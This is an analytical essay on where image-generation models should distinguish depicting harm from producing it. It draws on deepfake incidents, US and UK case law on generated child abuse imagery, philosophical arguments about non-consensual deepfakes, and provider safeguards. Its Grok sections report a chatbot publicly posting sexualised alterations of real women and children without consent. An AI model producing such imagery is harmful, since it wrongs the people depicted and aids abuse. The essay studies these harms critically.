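# Where image models should draw the line between depicting harm and producing it

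## What separates depicting harm from producing it

An image model is a computer program that makes pictures from a user's written description, called a prompt. Most current models can also edit an uploaded photograph, changing the setting, the clothes or the person in it. Many are diffusion models. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) explains for non-specialists that these models start from random noise and remove it step by step, shaping what is left towards visual concepts learned from billions of captioned pictures. OpenAI, Google and xAI run their models on their own servers, where they can check inputs and outputs. Other developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the provider's filters.

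Artists, reporters, film crews and satirists ask image models for violence, nudity, crime and real people, and abusers and fraudsters ask for the same things, often in the same words. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, the safety document for a current model, warns that the model's added realism could, without safeguards, allow more convincing deepfakes. A deepfake is a generated or altered picture, video or recording that falsely appears to show a real person or event. It usually depends on a likeness, which is a face, body or other feature by which viewers can recognise a particular person. Non-consensual intimate imagery means nude or sexual pictures of a real person, authentic or generated, made or shared without that person's consent. Sexual imagery of minors is called child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and has its own laws, which differ between countries on wholly generated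 pictures.

A picture depicts harm when its subject is something harmful, as in a war painting. It produces harm when making, possessing or using it injures, deceives or endangers someone. A picture can do both. It can also produce harm without depicting any, as a fake taxi receipt does when someone uses it to commit fraud.

### The same subject twice

Goya's *The Third of May 1808* shows French soldiers shooting Spanish captives at close range. An image model could make a photorealistic picture of soldiers shooting villagers, and somebody could post it with yesterday's date and the name of a real town. The subject is the same, but the second picture would make viewers believe in deaths that never happened, and some of them may act on that belief. In a less serious case, a picture of an elderly couple stripped to their underwear by robbers spread after protests in France on 17 October 2026.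 Theodosiou (2026) reported in *Image of elderly couple robbed during Paris protests is AI-generated* that detection tools had identified the picture as synthetic, though it would have misled nobody as an illustration in a novel.

With nudity, the more revealing image can be the less harmful one. A student's life drawing shows a naked body, but the sitter agreed to pose. *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok Undressing Controversy* (Hendrix, 2026) describes a South Carolina woman who posted a fully clothed photograph of herself on X in January 2026. The next day she found that Grok, the chatbot built into X, had turned it into a picture of her in a revealing bikini and posted it publicly. The drawing shows more skin, but the woman in the bikini picture is the one with a complaint, because she had not agreed to it. A picture of an undressed neighbour, made without the neighbour's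 consent, would differ from the life drawing in the same way, even if the two bodies looked alike.

The third pair is a passport in a film still and a passport that gets its holder through an identity check. American law has long dealt with a similar problem in pictures of banknotes. According to the Bureau of Engraving and Printing's *Currency Image Use*, a colour illustration of US currency is lawful only if it is less than three-quarters or more than one and a half times the real size in each dimension, it is one-sided, and the maker destroys the plates and files after the final use. These conditions apply regardless of the illustrator's intent and keep the picture from passing as money.

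Philosophers of language have terms for this difference. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Langton's "Speech Acts and Unspeakable Acts"*, lecture notes on a 1993 paper by the philosopher Rae Langton, separates what an utterance means, what a speaker does in making it, and what effects follow. "Shoot her" has one meaning, but the speaker may be advising or ordering, and the listener may or may not obey. Langton argued that pornography can rank women as inferior and legitimate their abuse, not just depict these things. The notes point out that a documentary or a police report might have the same content without doing either.

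Bátori (2015), in *Photographic Deception*, applies the scheme to pictures. He asks the reader to look at a photograph of a man on the tracks at a railway platform and to suppose that it is a poor-quality film still. The photograph is actually from a 2012 front page of the *New York Post*. Somebody had just pushed the man, and he died moments later. Learning this changes the reader's response, even though the image stays the same. Bátori holds that viewers assume, unless told otherwise, that a photograph depends on the scene in front of the camera, so that the picture would have looked different if the scene had. A photorealistic generated picture invites the same assumption, but there was no such scene.

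*How To Screw Things With Words* notes that many philosophers can accept that pornography depicts subordination, or helps to perpetuate it, but don't see how a picture could *be* subordination. Langton's argument that it can requires the makers of pornography to have a kind of authority, like an umpire's when calling a fault, and whether they have it is an empirical question. The distinction between depicting and producing harm holds either way, because producing harm includes causing an injury as well as constituting one. A forged prescription, for example, can cause harm without the forger having any authority, if a pharmacist fails to notice the forgery.

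### Six routes from a picture to an injury

Some generated images do harm because of the material used to make them. Ó Ciardha and colleagues point to LAION-5B, a widely used training set of five billion captioned images in which a researcher found links to CSAM. Early versions of the image model Stable Diffusion learned from data that included at least some illegal material. Offenders also adapt open-weight models to depict particular children, including known survivors of abuse. Calling the resulting images fictional does not remove this harm, because the child whose abuse supplied the material is real. This argument would not apply to a model whose developer had kept every such picture out of the training data, although that model might still combine innocent pictures of children with adult sexual material. The case against those outputs has to rest on other harms, such as that they could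 lower offenders' inhibitions and make investigators lose time telling real victims from synthetic ones. Ó Ciardha and colleagues list both known *and potential* harms, and the claim that such material leads people into offending is among the less certain ones.

A second kind of injury falls on the person shown, and it doesn't require deception. A girl whose classmates have seen an undressed picture of her still has to sit in a room with them, even if they all know that software made it. Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite a survey in which one in ten minors knew of peers who had used generative AI to make explicit images of other children. They also cite an analysis of financial sexual extortion reports: where the tactic was identifiable, 11% involved threats with fabricated sexual imagery of the child. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children,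 counts 316 under sexualisation. A collection of incidents can't give a rate, but it does show that such cases are not isolated. Calling the picture fiction doesn't excuse it as long as viewers can recognise the person. An adult's consent does remove the wrong, but only for the picture that the person agreed to.

Deception is different because labeling an image as fictional can prevent the harm entirely. A viewer who knows that a massacre is invented holds no false belief about it. But labels are hard to keep attached. OpenAI adds metadata and an invisible watermark to record that a picture was made with AI, but *Deepfakes Are Coming for Your Bank Account* (2026), in The Atlantic, points out that taking a screenshot is enough to strip the metadata. Viewers can't be relied on to recognize fakes without a label. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites studies in which people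 often did no better than chance at identifying deepfakes. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) found that people beat chance on generated images, though not by enough for many operational needs, and that half an hour of training helped. However, the trainees were US government analysts in 2024, and generated images have improved since.

False pictures also make people doubt true ones. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) describes the aftermath of a US strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, in which Iranian authorities reported about 170 dead. Iran's foreign minister posted an authentic photograph of rows of small graves, and some opposition accounts called it AI-generated. *AI image attempts to cast doubt on Gaza flooding hardship* (Driver) traces a fake photograph from November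 that purported to show a film crew staging the suffering of children in a flooded tent, although the tent floods were real. Labelling every invented picture does little for the families in Minab, because the photograph that people disbelieved was real.

An image can also be a tool for fraud. For the *Atlantic* article, a reporter used ChatGPT Images 2.0, the predecessor of OpenAI's current model, to make more than 100 fraudulent images, including opioid prescriptions, bank alerts, receipts, identity cards and passports. The OECD's *AI-Generated Fake IDs Used in Driving License Exam Fraud Uncovered in Turkey* (2026) reports that a criminal network put generated photographs resembling driving-test candidates on identity cards so that impostors could sit the exam.

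How convincing the forgeries are depends on who checks them. Biometric Update's *16 major AI image models found vulnerable to synthetic ID generation* reports that 92% of 75 attempts produced documents that looked authentic to human reviewers in an audit by AI or Not, which sells detection software. But Vinogradov (2026) argues in *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* that the models copy a document's surface look and little else. These findings are largely compatible. The *Atlantic* reporter doubted that her generated boarding pass would scan or that her driving licence would fool airport security, but thought the licence might well fool a hotel receptionist who accepts a photo of an ID.

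Diagrams can also produce harm by this route. *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu et al., 2026) uses the term "functional visual harm" for the risk in what a picture enables rather than what it depicts. It covers fabricated records, simulated screens, borrowed authority, persuasive packaging and diagrams that guide dangerous acts. Five raters compared 100 of the generated pictures with plain-text versions of the same requests. They judged the pictures more useful for the harmful purpose in all five categories, most of all for fabricated records and simulated screens. The raters assessed only apparent usefulness, and nobody tested whether the pictures fooled or hurt anyone. Still, the results suggest why calling a picture fiction does little to reduce this risk, since anyone can pause a film and copy a working diagram from a villain's wall. Prop makers make such objects safe by giving them a wrong size,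 a void field or a missing step.

Promotion of violence is harder to define, because the attitude a picture conveys matters as much as its content. A swastika can appear in a museum panel or on a recruiting poster. In a March 2025 post, *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, OpenAI's head of model behaviour argued against a total ban on the symbol because it also appears in educational and cultural settings. When Zhu and colleagues scored how well pictures served their harmful purpose, persuasive packaging averaged 4.09 out of 5 and fabricated records 3.57, so the models they tested were rather better at making propaganda than forgeries. Fiction is a weak defence here, because propaganda has always used invented scenes, and an invented massacre can glorify its killers as effectively as a real one. A story does give its maker room to condemn what it shows, which a single picture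 often doesn't.

The last route is harm to the viewer, who may also be the person who requested the picture. An essay from the Prindle Institute (2024) considers a user who enters xenophobic fears into an image generator and gets a frightening picture back. The picture wrongs the people it caricatures and feeds the user's fear. Graphic pictures can shock, and pictures that make self-harm or starvation attractive can endanger someone already at risk. Knowing that a scene is invented often softens the shock, as Bátori's railway photograph suggests by contrast, but it does not protect viewers from being drawn to imitate what they see. People also differ in what disturbs them. *Just a strange pic* (2025), which analysed annotators' reasons for their safety labels on generated images, found that fixed categories hid much of this disagreement. Warnings and viewer choice therefore reduce this kind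 of harm more than any single verdict on the picture.

The table shows how the most common legal and ethical defences apply to these six routes. If a defence *removes* the harm, nobody is injured by that route. If it *may justify* the picture, someone is still injured, but something else may outweigh the injury.

| Route | No real victim | Consent of the person shown | Art | News | Satire | Fiction |
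|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reusing real abuse | Removes it only if no real abuse went into the model or the picture | No | No | No | No | No |
| Wronging the person shown | Removes it | Removes it for an adult, within the terms agreed | May justify | May justify | May justify | No, while the person is recognisable |
| Deceiving viewers | No | No | Removes it if the picture is plainly art | No; a news setting makes it worse | Removes it if viewers see the joke | Removes it while the label stays attached |
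| Serving as a tool | No | No | Only if the object cannot work | No | Only if the object cannot work | Only if the object cannot work |
| Promoting violence | No | No | May weaken it | May justify, in reports on propaganda | May weaken or reverse it | May weaken it |
| Distressing or endangering the viewer | May weaken it | No; the viewer's own choice matters more | May justify | May justify | Rarely helps | May weaken the shock, not the danger |

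### Pencil, camera, publisher, model

The defences in the table were developed for people who make or publish pictures, and an image model fits neither description well. Unlike a pencil, it contributes skill and takes instructions. It also doesn't need a scene, whereas a photographer who wants a picture of a robbery has to find or stage one. It differs from a publisher too, who judges a finished work knowing its caption, author and surrounding pages, and can ask the author questions.

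An image model makes the picture itself, from a sentence or two, with little information about the person asking. The film or article the picture is meant for may not exist yet. Unlike a pencil maker, the provider has several chances to check how its product is being used. OpenAI's system has separate checks for the request, any uploaded picture, and the output before the user sees it. But the last check covers a single image without its caption, and the user can then take the file anywhere. A picture made as honest concept art can later be passed off as a news photograph without any change to the image.

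Image models also work at a much larger scale than illustrators. A class action over Grok alleges, according to the ABA Journal, that the chatbot posted more than 4.4 million images to X in nine days around the New Year of 2026, and that 41% to 65% of them contained sexualised content. Even a small fraction of that alleged output would be beyond any illustrator. A mistaken rule in a model therefore affects every similar request, whether the rule allows too much or refuses too much.

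How much an image model's developer resembles a pencil maker depends on how it offers the model. Grok on X makes pictures and publishes them, so xAI can't claim not to know where they go. The developer of an open-weight model is more like the pencil maker because it isn't there when someone requests an image, though it is still responsible for what went into the training data.

Many people think only the user produces harm, because the user knows that the face is a neighbour's, chooses the caption and posts the image. During the Grok scandal, an X account sympathetic to Grok wrote that criticism of the chatbot was "like blaming a pen for writing something bad." Elon Musk, who controls xAI, replied that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it, according to Gizmodo's *xAI Loses Legal Battle Against Minnesota Nudification Law*.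 xAI acted on that view in July 2026, when it sued a South Carolina man for allegedly generating CSAM with Grok. This was its first such suit against a user, and it was itself facing suits that put the responsibility on xAI, according to *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The user is responsible, as the objection says, but is not the only one responsible. American Inns of Court's *Unmoderated and Unhinged* argues that if one person asked another to make an illegal sexual picture, the law would hold both liable. Section 230 leaves room for a similar view in US internet law. The statute generally shields websites from liability for what their users post, but it covers only information that someone else provides, and Lawfare notes that anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating information counts as a provider. The Regulatory Review's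 *Section 230 and AI-Driven Platforms* (2026) concludes that generated content belongs solely to neither the user nor the chatbot.

The courts have not settled the matter. A federal judge declined to suspend a Minnesota law that lets the state fine companies for enabling the creation of AI nudes of real people, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026). The state can enforce the law while xAI challenges it, but the judge has yet to rule on xAI's constitutional claims. The California class action is also going ahead, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

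The moral version of the reply rests on foreseeable assistance, which has to mean foreseeing harm from a particular job. A locksmith can foresee that some customer will misuse a blank key, but that general foresight doesn't make selling blanks wrong. Cutting a key from a stranger's photograph of somebody else's front-door key is wrong, because the locksmith can foresee the harm from that specific request. Image models often receive requests of this second kind, in which the user states the harmful purpose. In Zhu and colleagues' benchmark, at least four of five human reviewers had to agree that each of the 669 prompts stated a clear harmful objective, yet the eleven generators refused only 2.45% of them on average.

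On this argument, a provider's share of the blame depends on how much of the harm is complete when the image is generated. A photograph altered to undress a real woman wrongs her as soon as it exists, and the provider can learn nearly everything that matters from the upload and the prompt, except whether she agreed. A forged prescription is also usable as soon as it is generated. An image of a massacre, whether it looks painted or realistic, usually deceives people only after someone attaches a false date and place. A provider who had no sign of that plan has a much stronger claim to have supplied only a picture.

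## Pictures in which no real person was harmed

The simplest defence of a disturbing picture is that nobody in it exists. On this view, a government may ban a picture only for harm that the picture does to someone. Making a wholly invented scene harms nobody, so a government may not ban it for what it shows.

Most people rely on some version of this argument whenever they enjoy a crime film. But neither premise mentions violence, so the argument protects invented sexual pictures of children as much as invented murders. It also starts from harm of any kind but rules out only harm in the making, and a picture that hurt nobody when it was made can still hurt somebody later. In cases about child sexual abuse, American courts have dealt with this gap by requiring a direct link between the picture and the later harm.

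### From Ferber to Free Speech Coalition

In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court put child pornography in a category of its own, outside the protection of the First Amendment. New York had prosecuted Ferber for selling two films to an undercover police officer. State law prohibited promoting sexual performances by children under 16, even if the material was not legally obscene. The Miller test limits obscenity to patently offensive sexual works without serious value. New York's highest court struck the law down because it could apply to medical and educational works, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision.

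The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *New York v. Ferber* quotes the Supreme Court's central reason for letting states ban child pornography, which is that the films are "a permanent record of the children's participation" and circulating them makes the injury worse. The Court added that sales give producers a motive to abuse more children, and that the value of such performances is "exceedingly modest, if not de minimis". A producer with a scientific or artistic purpose could use young-looking adults instead.

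Apart from the remark about value, this reasoning applies only if a real child was involved. Congress went further in 1996 and banned any computer-generated image that "appears to be" of a minor engaging in sexual conduct. A trade association for the adult-entertainment industry challenged the ban, and the U.S. Supreme Court struck it down in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). The films in *Ferber* were records of abuse, whereas the new law prohibited speech that "records no crime and creates no victims by its production". Justice Kennedy, who wrote the opinion, also thought the ban far too broad. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, his examples of what it might cover were a picture in a psychology manual and films such as *Romeo and Juliet* and *Traffic*.

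The ruling did not protect obscene pictures. It also left in place a separate ban on "morphing", which means altering innocent photographs of real children to make them sexual. Nobody had challenged that ban, and the Court remarked that morphed pictures do affect the interests of real children.

### Anderegg

Congress tried again in 2003 with the PROTECT Act, which prohibits obscene depictions of minors whether or not the minor exists. Prosecutors have now used it against Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin man accused of generating sexual images of children with Stable Diffusion on his own laptop and sending some to a minor on Instagram. He faced charges of production, distribution, transfer to a minor and possession. On 25 August 2026 the federal Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal of the possession charge, in an opinion that Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg*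 (2026) reproduces in full.

The judges worked from three precedents. *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) gives people a right to possess obscene material in their own homes. *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) makes an exception for material showing real children, to protect those children and shrink the market for their abuse. The government conceded that Anderegg's images showed no actual child, but argued that the exception should cover them anyway. The judges replied that *Free Speech Coalition* had already rejected every reason the government gave. They had "some misgivings" about following that 2002 ruling, and two of the three wrote separately that further guidance from the Supreme Court would help.

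The decision covers only keeping such pictures at home. The production charge stands, and anyone who generates a picture has also produced it. The decision does not cover receiving obscene pictures either. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton*, the Eighth Circuit rejected a constitutional challenge from a man convicted over anime images, on the ground that the First Amendment does not protect obscenity whether the children are real or fictional. The Supreme Court held in 1973 that the right to keep obscene material does not include a right to have somebody supply it. *Anderegg* therefore does not help a user whose request a hosted model refuses, and the First Amendment in any case restrains governments, not companies.

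### Harm in the making

Courts have so far considered the claim that invented pictures have no victims mostly in light of the technology of 2002, when computer graphics did not learn from photographs. Image models learn from photographs, sometimes including real abuse images. The concurring judges in *Anderegg* saw a legal consequence that the government had not raised. If people want real abuse images to train models on, generated pictures could increase the demand for real ones, and the market argument from *Osborne* would apply again.

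The usual reply, that a model learns from too many pictures for any single output to circulate a particular child's abuse, fails for a model that an offender has tuned on images of one known survivor. A court can sometimes find out how somebody trained the model, but someone who comes across the picture online usually can't. The judges in *Anderegg* thought the record before them was too thin to settle the question.

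A generated picture may also show a recognisable child. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a UK organisation that finds and assesses online abuse material, reported in *AI becoming 'child sexual abuse machine'* (2026) that it found 3,440 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 the year before, and that such videos often included real, recognisable victims. According to CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*, a British removal service received 420 reports in the first half of 2026 from children who believed that someone had faked sexual images of them, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Some of those fakes may not have involved AI, because the figures include other kinds of editing. But the argument for permission doesn't apply to any of them, because the victim is a real child.

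Accidental resemblance is harder to deal with. A model trained on photographs of real people could produce the face of a child whom neither the user nor the provider recognises, and nobody has a list of every child's face to check against. Prosecutors could concede after an investigation that Anderegg's pictures showed no actual child, but a provider has to decide in seconds, before the picture exists.

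### Harm afterwards

American courts want a direct link between a picture and any harm that comes later. The most serious of these later harms, and the one that technology has changed most, is that investigators struggle to tell real victims from invented ones. The Supreme Court dealt with this problem briefly in 2002, saying that lawful speech does not lose its protection because it resembles unlawful speech. Justice Thomas agreed with the result but warned that the answer might change if technology made it impossible to prove that a real child was involved. The concurring judges in *Anderegg* wrote that, according to some experts, technology may have reached that point. They cited the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for reports of abuse material, which says that even pictures of no real child strain police resources and make real victims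 harder to identify. They also noted that offenders may make pictures of real abuse look computer-generated.

*AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF assessed 6,310 AI-generated images as illegal in the first half of 2026, up from 4,512 in all of 2025. Each of those images took up an analyst's time. The counts include only what analysts found, and more searching would find more, so they don't measure how much exists.

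A defender of permission can answer that police need better detection, not a wider ban. This is partly right, but detection tools give only probabilities. If a tool wrongly labels a photograph of a real child as generated, investigators may stop looking for that child. That is a much worse error than wasting a week on a child who doesn't exist, so it is sensible to search in doubtful cases, and investigators would then still lose time searching for children who don't exist.

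Abusers can use such pictures to groom children by persuading them that sexual activity is normal. The *Anderegg* judges accepted that abusers use obscene images in this way, and a convincing generated picture presumably works as well as a photograph. The Supreme Court held in 2002 that the government can't ban material for adults just because it might reach children. Anderegg's case suggests a more practical answer, because transferring obscene material to a minor is a crime in itself, and he still faces that charge. But such a charge can succeed only after an adult has already approached a child.

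The government also argued that generated pictures make abuse seem normal to the people who look at them, but the evidence for this is weak. The judges reviewed some of the research and called the results inconclusive. In a 2021 study by the US Sentencing Commission, 43.9% of people sentenced for possession had also engaged in aggravating conduct before or alongside the offence, but that figure doesn't establish whether the pictures led to the conduct. The Commission had written in 2012 that, according to most research, viewing such material does not cause people to commit sex offences in the absence of other risk factors. *Free Speech Coalition* left room for stronger evidence of a link, but the judges in *Anderegg* complained that the government mostly repeated what it had said in 2002.

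One argument in the 2002 opinion now looks weaker. The government had claimed that banning virtual material would help shrink the market for real images. The Court answered that if the two were interchangeable, fakes would drive out real images, because few producers would risk prison by abusing children if they could use a computer instead. The IWF called 2025 the worst year on record for abuse material found by its analysts, with AI-generated material adding to the total. That doesn't suggest fakes are replacing real images, although a count that combines the two is weak evidence either way. The Court's reasoning also assumed that abusers record children mainly to supply a market.

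### British law

British law doesn't require a victim when a picture is realistic, so the possession charge that failed in Wisconsin would have had a firm legal basis in London. Since 1994 the Protection of Children Act has applied to "pseudo-photographs", which are images that appear to be photographs, however they were made. The Japan Times reported that most of the AI videos the IWF found in early 2025 were so realistic that UK law treated them as actual footage. The Coroners and Justice Act 2009 also makes it a crime in England, Wales and Northern Ireland to possess certain obscene drawings of children.

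The UK has also made it a crime to adapt or distribute AI models designed to generate abuse material, as bdnews24 noted in *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026). The ban applies to people who tune open-weight models for others, whom a law about pictures might not cover.

British prosecutors do not have to prove that a child exists, which removes much of the difficulty that worried Justice Thomas. But this also lets the law imprison someone for privately keeping an invented picture, without proof that he has hurt or would hurt anyone. An American who accepts the first premise of the argument for permission will find that hard to justify. Canada's law falls in between, because the Sharpe case of 2001 exempted some private, self-made works.

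### The gamer's dilemma

Philosophers have debated the same contrast outside constitutional law. *The gamer's dilemma* (Luck, 2009) starts from the fact that millions of people direct video game characters to murder other characters. Players usually defend this by saying that nobody actually dies, but nobody would be hurt either if they directed a character to abuse a computer-controlled child, which almost everyone thinks would be wrong. Unless the two acts differ in some morally relevant way, either both are permissible or neither is.

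The obvious explanations for treating virtual murder and virtual child abuse differently face objections. If the reason were children's special status, the virtual murder of a child should provoke the same reaction as virtual abuse, but people tolerate it in some games. Another explanation is that players kill in order to win, whereas only a sexual interest in children could explain choosing virtual abuse. But some players enjoy the killing, and a designer could make the abuse a step towards winning.

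IEET's *The Gamer's Dilemma* examines a more promising solution by the philosopher Christopher Bartel. He argues that a virtual murder only represents a murder, whereas virtual child abuse is a sexual depiction of a child and so may itself be child pornography. This is close to the distinction between depicting harm and producing it, but it still requires an explanation of what is wrong with child pornography when no child took part. Ferber's reasons don't apply, because they are about real children. Bartel turns to the idea that such material makes inequality sexually attractive, which would wrong a whole group. But that idea would also condemn much legal adult pornography, and it barely applies to a game that implies the abuse without showing it.

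The other way to resolve the dilemma is to deny that virtual murder is acceptable. *Is It Distinctively Wrong to Simulate Doing Wrong?* argues that virtual murder, like virtual abuse, is wrong whether or not it affects how players behave. This position is consistent, but it implies that an ordinary pastime is wrong and doesn't explain why virtual abuse seems so much worse. It also depends on a distinction between simulating a wrong and representing one in other ways, as a film does. Someone who asks a model for a picture of a murder isn't obviously simulating anything, so the argument may not apply to image models.

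Bartel's answer is the more useful one for pictures because a picture can be used to cause harm after it is made, which is easy to overlook when discussing games. The dilemma stipulates that nobody is harmed, and that may well be true of an act inside a game. But the owner of a generated picture of child abuse can send it to a child, trade it, or mix it with photographs of real abuse, and it works about as well as a real picture for each of these purposes. A picture of an invented murder has no comparable use. Police wouldn't confuse it with evidence of a real killing unless someone presented it as real, and collectors don't trade it as a substitute for committing murder.

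### Why providers make no exception for fiction

An invented victim is usually a good excuse for a violent scene, because it removes the main objection, that the picture wrongs somebody. A particular picture may still deceive viewers or glorify killing, but a provider can look for signs of that, such as a real town and a recent date in the prompt. Refusing all such scenes would also block war painting, history teaching, horror and much of ordinary cinema.

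Sexual content involving minors differs on both counts. The provider can't establish that the child is invented, and if it guesses wrong, it has made a sexual picture of a real child, which no later correction can undo. Even if the child is invented, the picture can be used for grooming and can waste investigators' time. Refusal also prevents little legitimate work. Films about abuse, prevention campaigns and court reports don't need sexual pictures of children, and a model can still illustrate all three. Justice Kennedy's film examples show that refusal would affect some works, but these are few and can usually make the scene another way. This argument does not depend on the doubtful claim that pictures turn viewers into abusers.

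The rule also needs less justification than a criminal statute. *Free Speech Coalition* was about what Congress may send people to prison for, whereas a company that declines to make a picture leaves the user free to draw it, subject to the law. An exception for honest novelists might be defensible in principle, but the provider would have to grant it based on a typed claim that any offender could also make.

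OpenAI's most recent measures apply the rule to attempts as well as pictures. Its *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, published on 16 November 2026, announced a detection tool, interventions for users, guidance for developers and support for investigators. When someone tries to find abusive material, ChatGPT now shows a warning that explains the consequences and points to sources of help, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). OpenAI also removes the conversation and pauses the account for 24 hours. Repeated attempts can lead to closure of the account or a report to the authorities. Ó Ciardha, whose work on offenders' use of image models appeared earlier, was one of the advisers.

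The detection tool is a classifier, a program that scores pictures for signs of abuse so that human reviewers know what to look at. OpenAI built it with help from NCMEC and gives vetted organisations free access. A separate signal indicates whether the material may be AI-generated, which bears on the identification problem. On pictures uploaded by users, OpenAI estimated that the new tool would flag 48% fewer images than its existing one while finding about the same number of abusive ones, so a flagged picture would be about twice as likely to be abusive. At fal, a company that tried the tool early, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. That makes the flags useful for directing reviewers' attention but a poor basis for punishing anyone automatically.

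The tool also covers drawings and animations, and SafetyKit, another early tester, found that it detected 90% of cases in which these sexualised children. The absolute rule has the least support when it is applied to drawings. Nobody mistakes a cartoon for a photograph of a missing child, and a cartoon character rarely has a real child's face. In the United States a drawing that isn't obscene may well be lawful. The remaining reasons for the rule are that a cartoon may work quite well for grooming and that refusing to make one does little harm. Those reasons are probably enough for a company's own rule, but they would be weak grounds for a prison sentence.

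## Pictures of real people made without their consent

When someone uses software to make a sexual picture of a woman without her consent, the scene it shows never took place, and the maker may have used only photographs she posted herself. Almost everyone thinks the maker has wronged her, but philosophers disagree about why. The wrong could lie in making the picture, in showing it to others, or in getting others to believe it, and these answers lead to different rules.

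### The pervert's dilemma

In 2020 the philosopher Carl Öhman described what he called the pervert's dilemma. Someone takes a video that a woman has posted publicly and uses it to make a pornographic deepfake of her, knowing that she would disapprove. Öhman stipulates that she can never find out and that nobody can ever pass the film on, so it can't hurt her feelings or her reputation. He expects most people to say that the maker still does something wrong, though he admits he has no data on this. But most people also accept private sexual fantasies about others, which are built from public glimpses in much the same way, also without their consent.

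Effort doesn't clearly distinguish a secret deepfake from a fantasy, because an elaborate fantasy also takes effort and software has reduced the effort of making a deepfake to almost nothing. Nor does it help that a deepfake is a physical file somebody could share, because the two conditions rule out sharing. So it seems that either the secret deepfake is acceptable or the fantasy isn't.

Öhman's solution is to look at the practice instead of the single act. Men make most deepfake pornography, for other men, using women who have not agreed, and Öhman argues that the practice as a whole helps to reduce women to sexual objects, even though no single film makes a noticeable difference. He concedes that one film kept secret is no worse than a fantasy. He doesn't think that fantasising in general has this effect, although particular fantasies may be objectionable.

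On this account, labelling a film does not make it less objectionable, because a labelled film belongs to the same practice. The objection might not apply to a drawing. Öhman imagines a man who draws realistic pornographic pictures of women he has seen that day, and says that whether this is wrong depends on what such drawing does in a given society. He knows of no common practice of this kind that serves to oppress women today.

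Öhman's reasoning explains a wrong to women in general, but it explains little of the wrong done to the particular woman in the picture. The South Carolina woman whom Grok depicted in a bikini was complaining about what had happened to her. By this reasoning, a man would have even less of a complaint. The reasoning works much better against a provider, because a company whose model makes millions of pictures largely determines whether the practice exists at all, while a single user can truthfully say that his one film changes nothing.

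By contrast, de Ruiter (2021), in *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes*, starts from the person shown. She asks whether that person would object, whether the deepfake deceives viewers, and what its maker intended. The objection matters most to her, for two reasons. She holds, following Kant, that nobody may use another person merely as a means. She also draws on Maurice Merleau-Ponty to argue that people are their bodies rather than simply owning them, and that others know them by their face and voice. She quotes a woman who found a deepfake of herself and desperately wanted to say "That's not me!"

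De Ruiter concludes that people have a right to digital self-representation, which forbids others from manipulating data representing their face or voice to make hyper-realistic footage to which the person depicted would object. A labelled deepfake still wrongs a person who would object to it, even though the label removes the deception. The right doesn't cover drawings because they aren't hyper-realistic.

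Öhman's secret film is the hardest case for de Ruiter. She writes that a pornographic deepfake would wrong its target even if nobody else saw it, but in Öhman's case the target doesn't see it either. Her argument from Merleau-Ponty is about how other people come to know us, so it presumably requires them to see something. Her argument from Kant still applies, since the maker ignores the woman's will, but it seems to apply equally to a fantasy she would hate. De Ruiter's test is also too broad if taken literally, because politicians object to many fair pictures of themselves. She accepts that nobody can fully control how others portray them, and leaves the exact limits of the right to later work.

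Daniel Story and Ryan Jenkins argued in 2023 that people have a right not to have others tamper with their social identity, because everyone has an interest in managing their own relations with others. In their view, distributing a pornographic deepfake without consent violates this right and is therefore inherently wrong, meaning that the violation always counts against the act, even if something else could outweigh it. They consider making one to watch alone worrying but say it may not be inherently wrong, because tampering implies an intention to change how others see the person.

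Story and Jenkins also think labels don't solve the problem, because a false impression can survive a correction. They consider a deepfake worse the harder it is to doubt. A drawing is less serious because it is easier to doubt, though sharing it may still be wrong. They don't object to trivial changes, such as a popular clip that put Jim Carrey's face on Tobey Maguire's Spider-Man.

The Oxford philosopher James Kirkpatrick notes that existing accounts of what is wrong with deepfakes appeal to psychological or reputational harm, damage to trust in recordings, or social injustice. He suggests that making a deepfake, even one kept secret, can wrong someone without harming them, because the maker usurps their authority over their own image. Similarly, someone who reads a friend's diary and puts it back unnoticed has wronged the friend, even if nothing comes of it. But a defender of fantasy will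 answer that the diary was private and the photographs were not, so the comparison doesn't settle the dilemma.

An image provider doesn't have to settle whether a deepfake that stays secret is wrong. Öhman's conditions are almost never met outside a thought experiment, and Story and Jenkins suggest that a perfectly secure deepfake would need something like an offline computer in a bunker. A provider that makes the picture on its own servers can't guarantee that the user will keep it secret, and can't take it back if the user shares it. Story and Jenkins's argument against distribution is therefore a good enough reason to refuse.

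### Grok in December 2025 and January 2026

Grok often posted such images publicly as soon as it made them. In late December 2025, people began asking the chatbot's public account on X to alter photographs of real women and children by removing their clothes, putting them in bikinis or arranging them in sexual poses. Interest surged on 31 December, when Elon Musk shared a generated picture of himself in a bikini.

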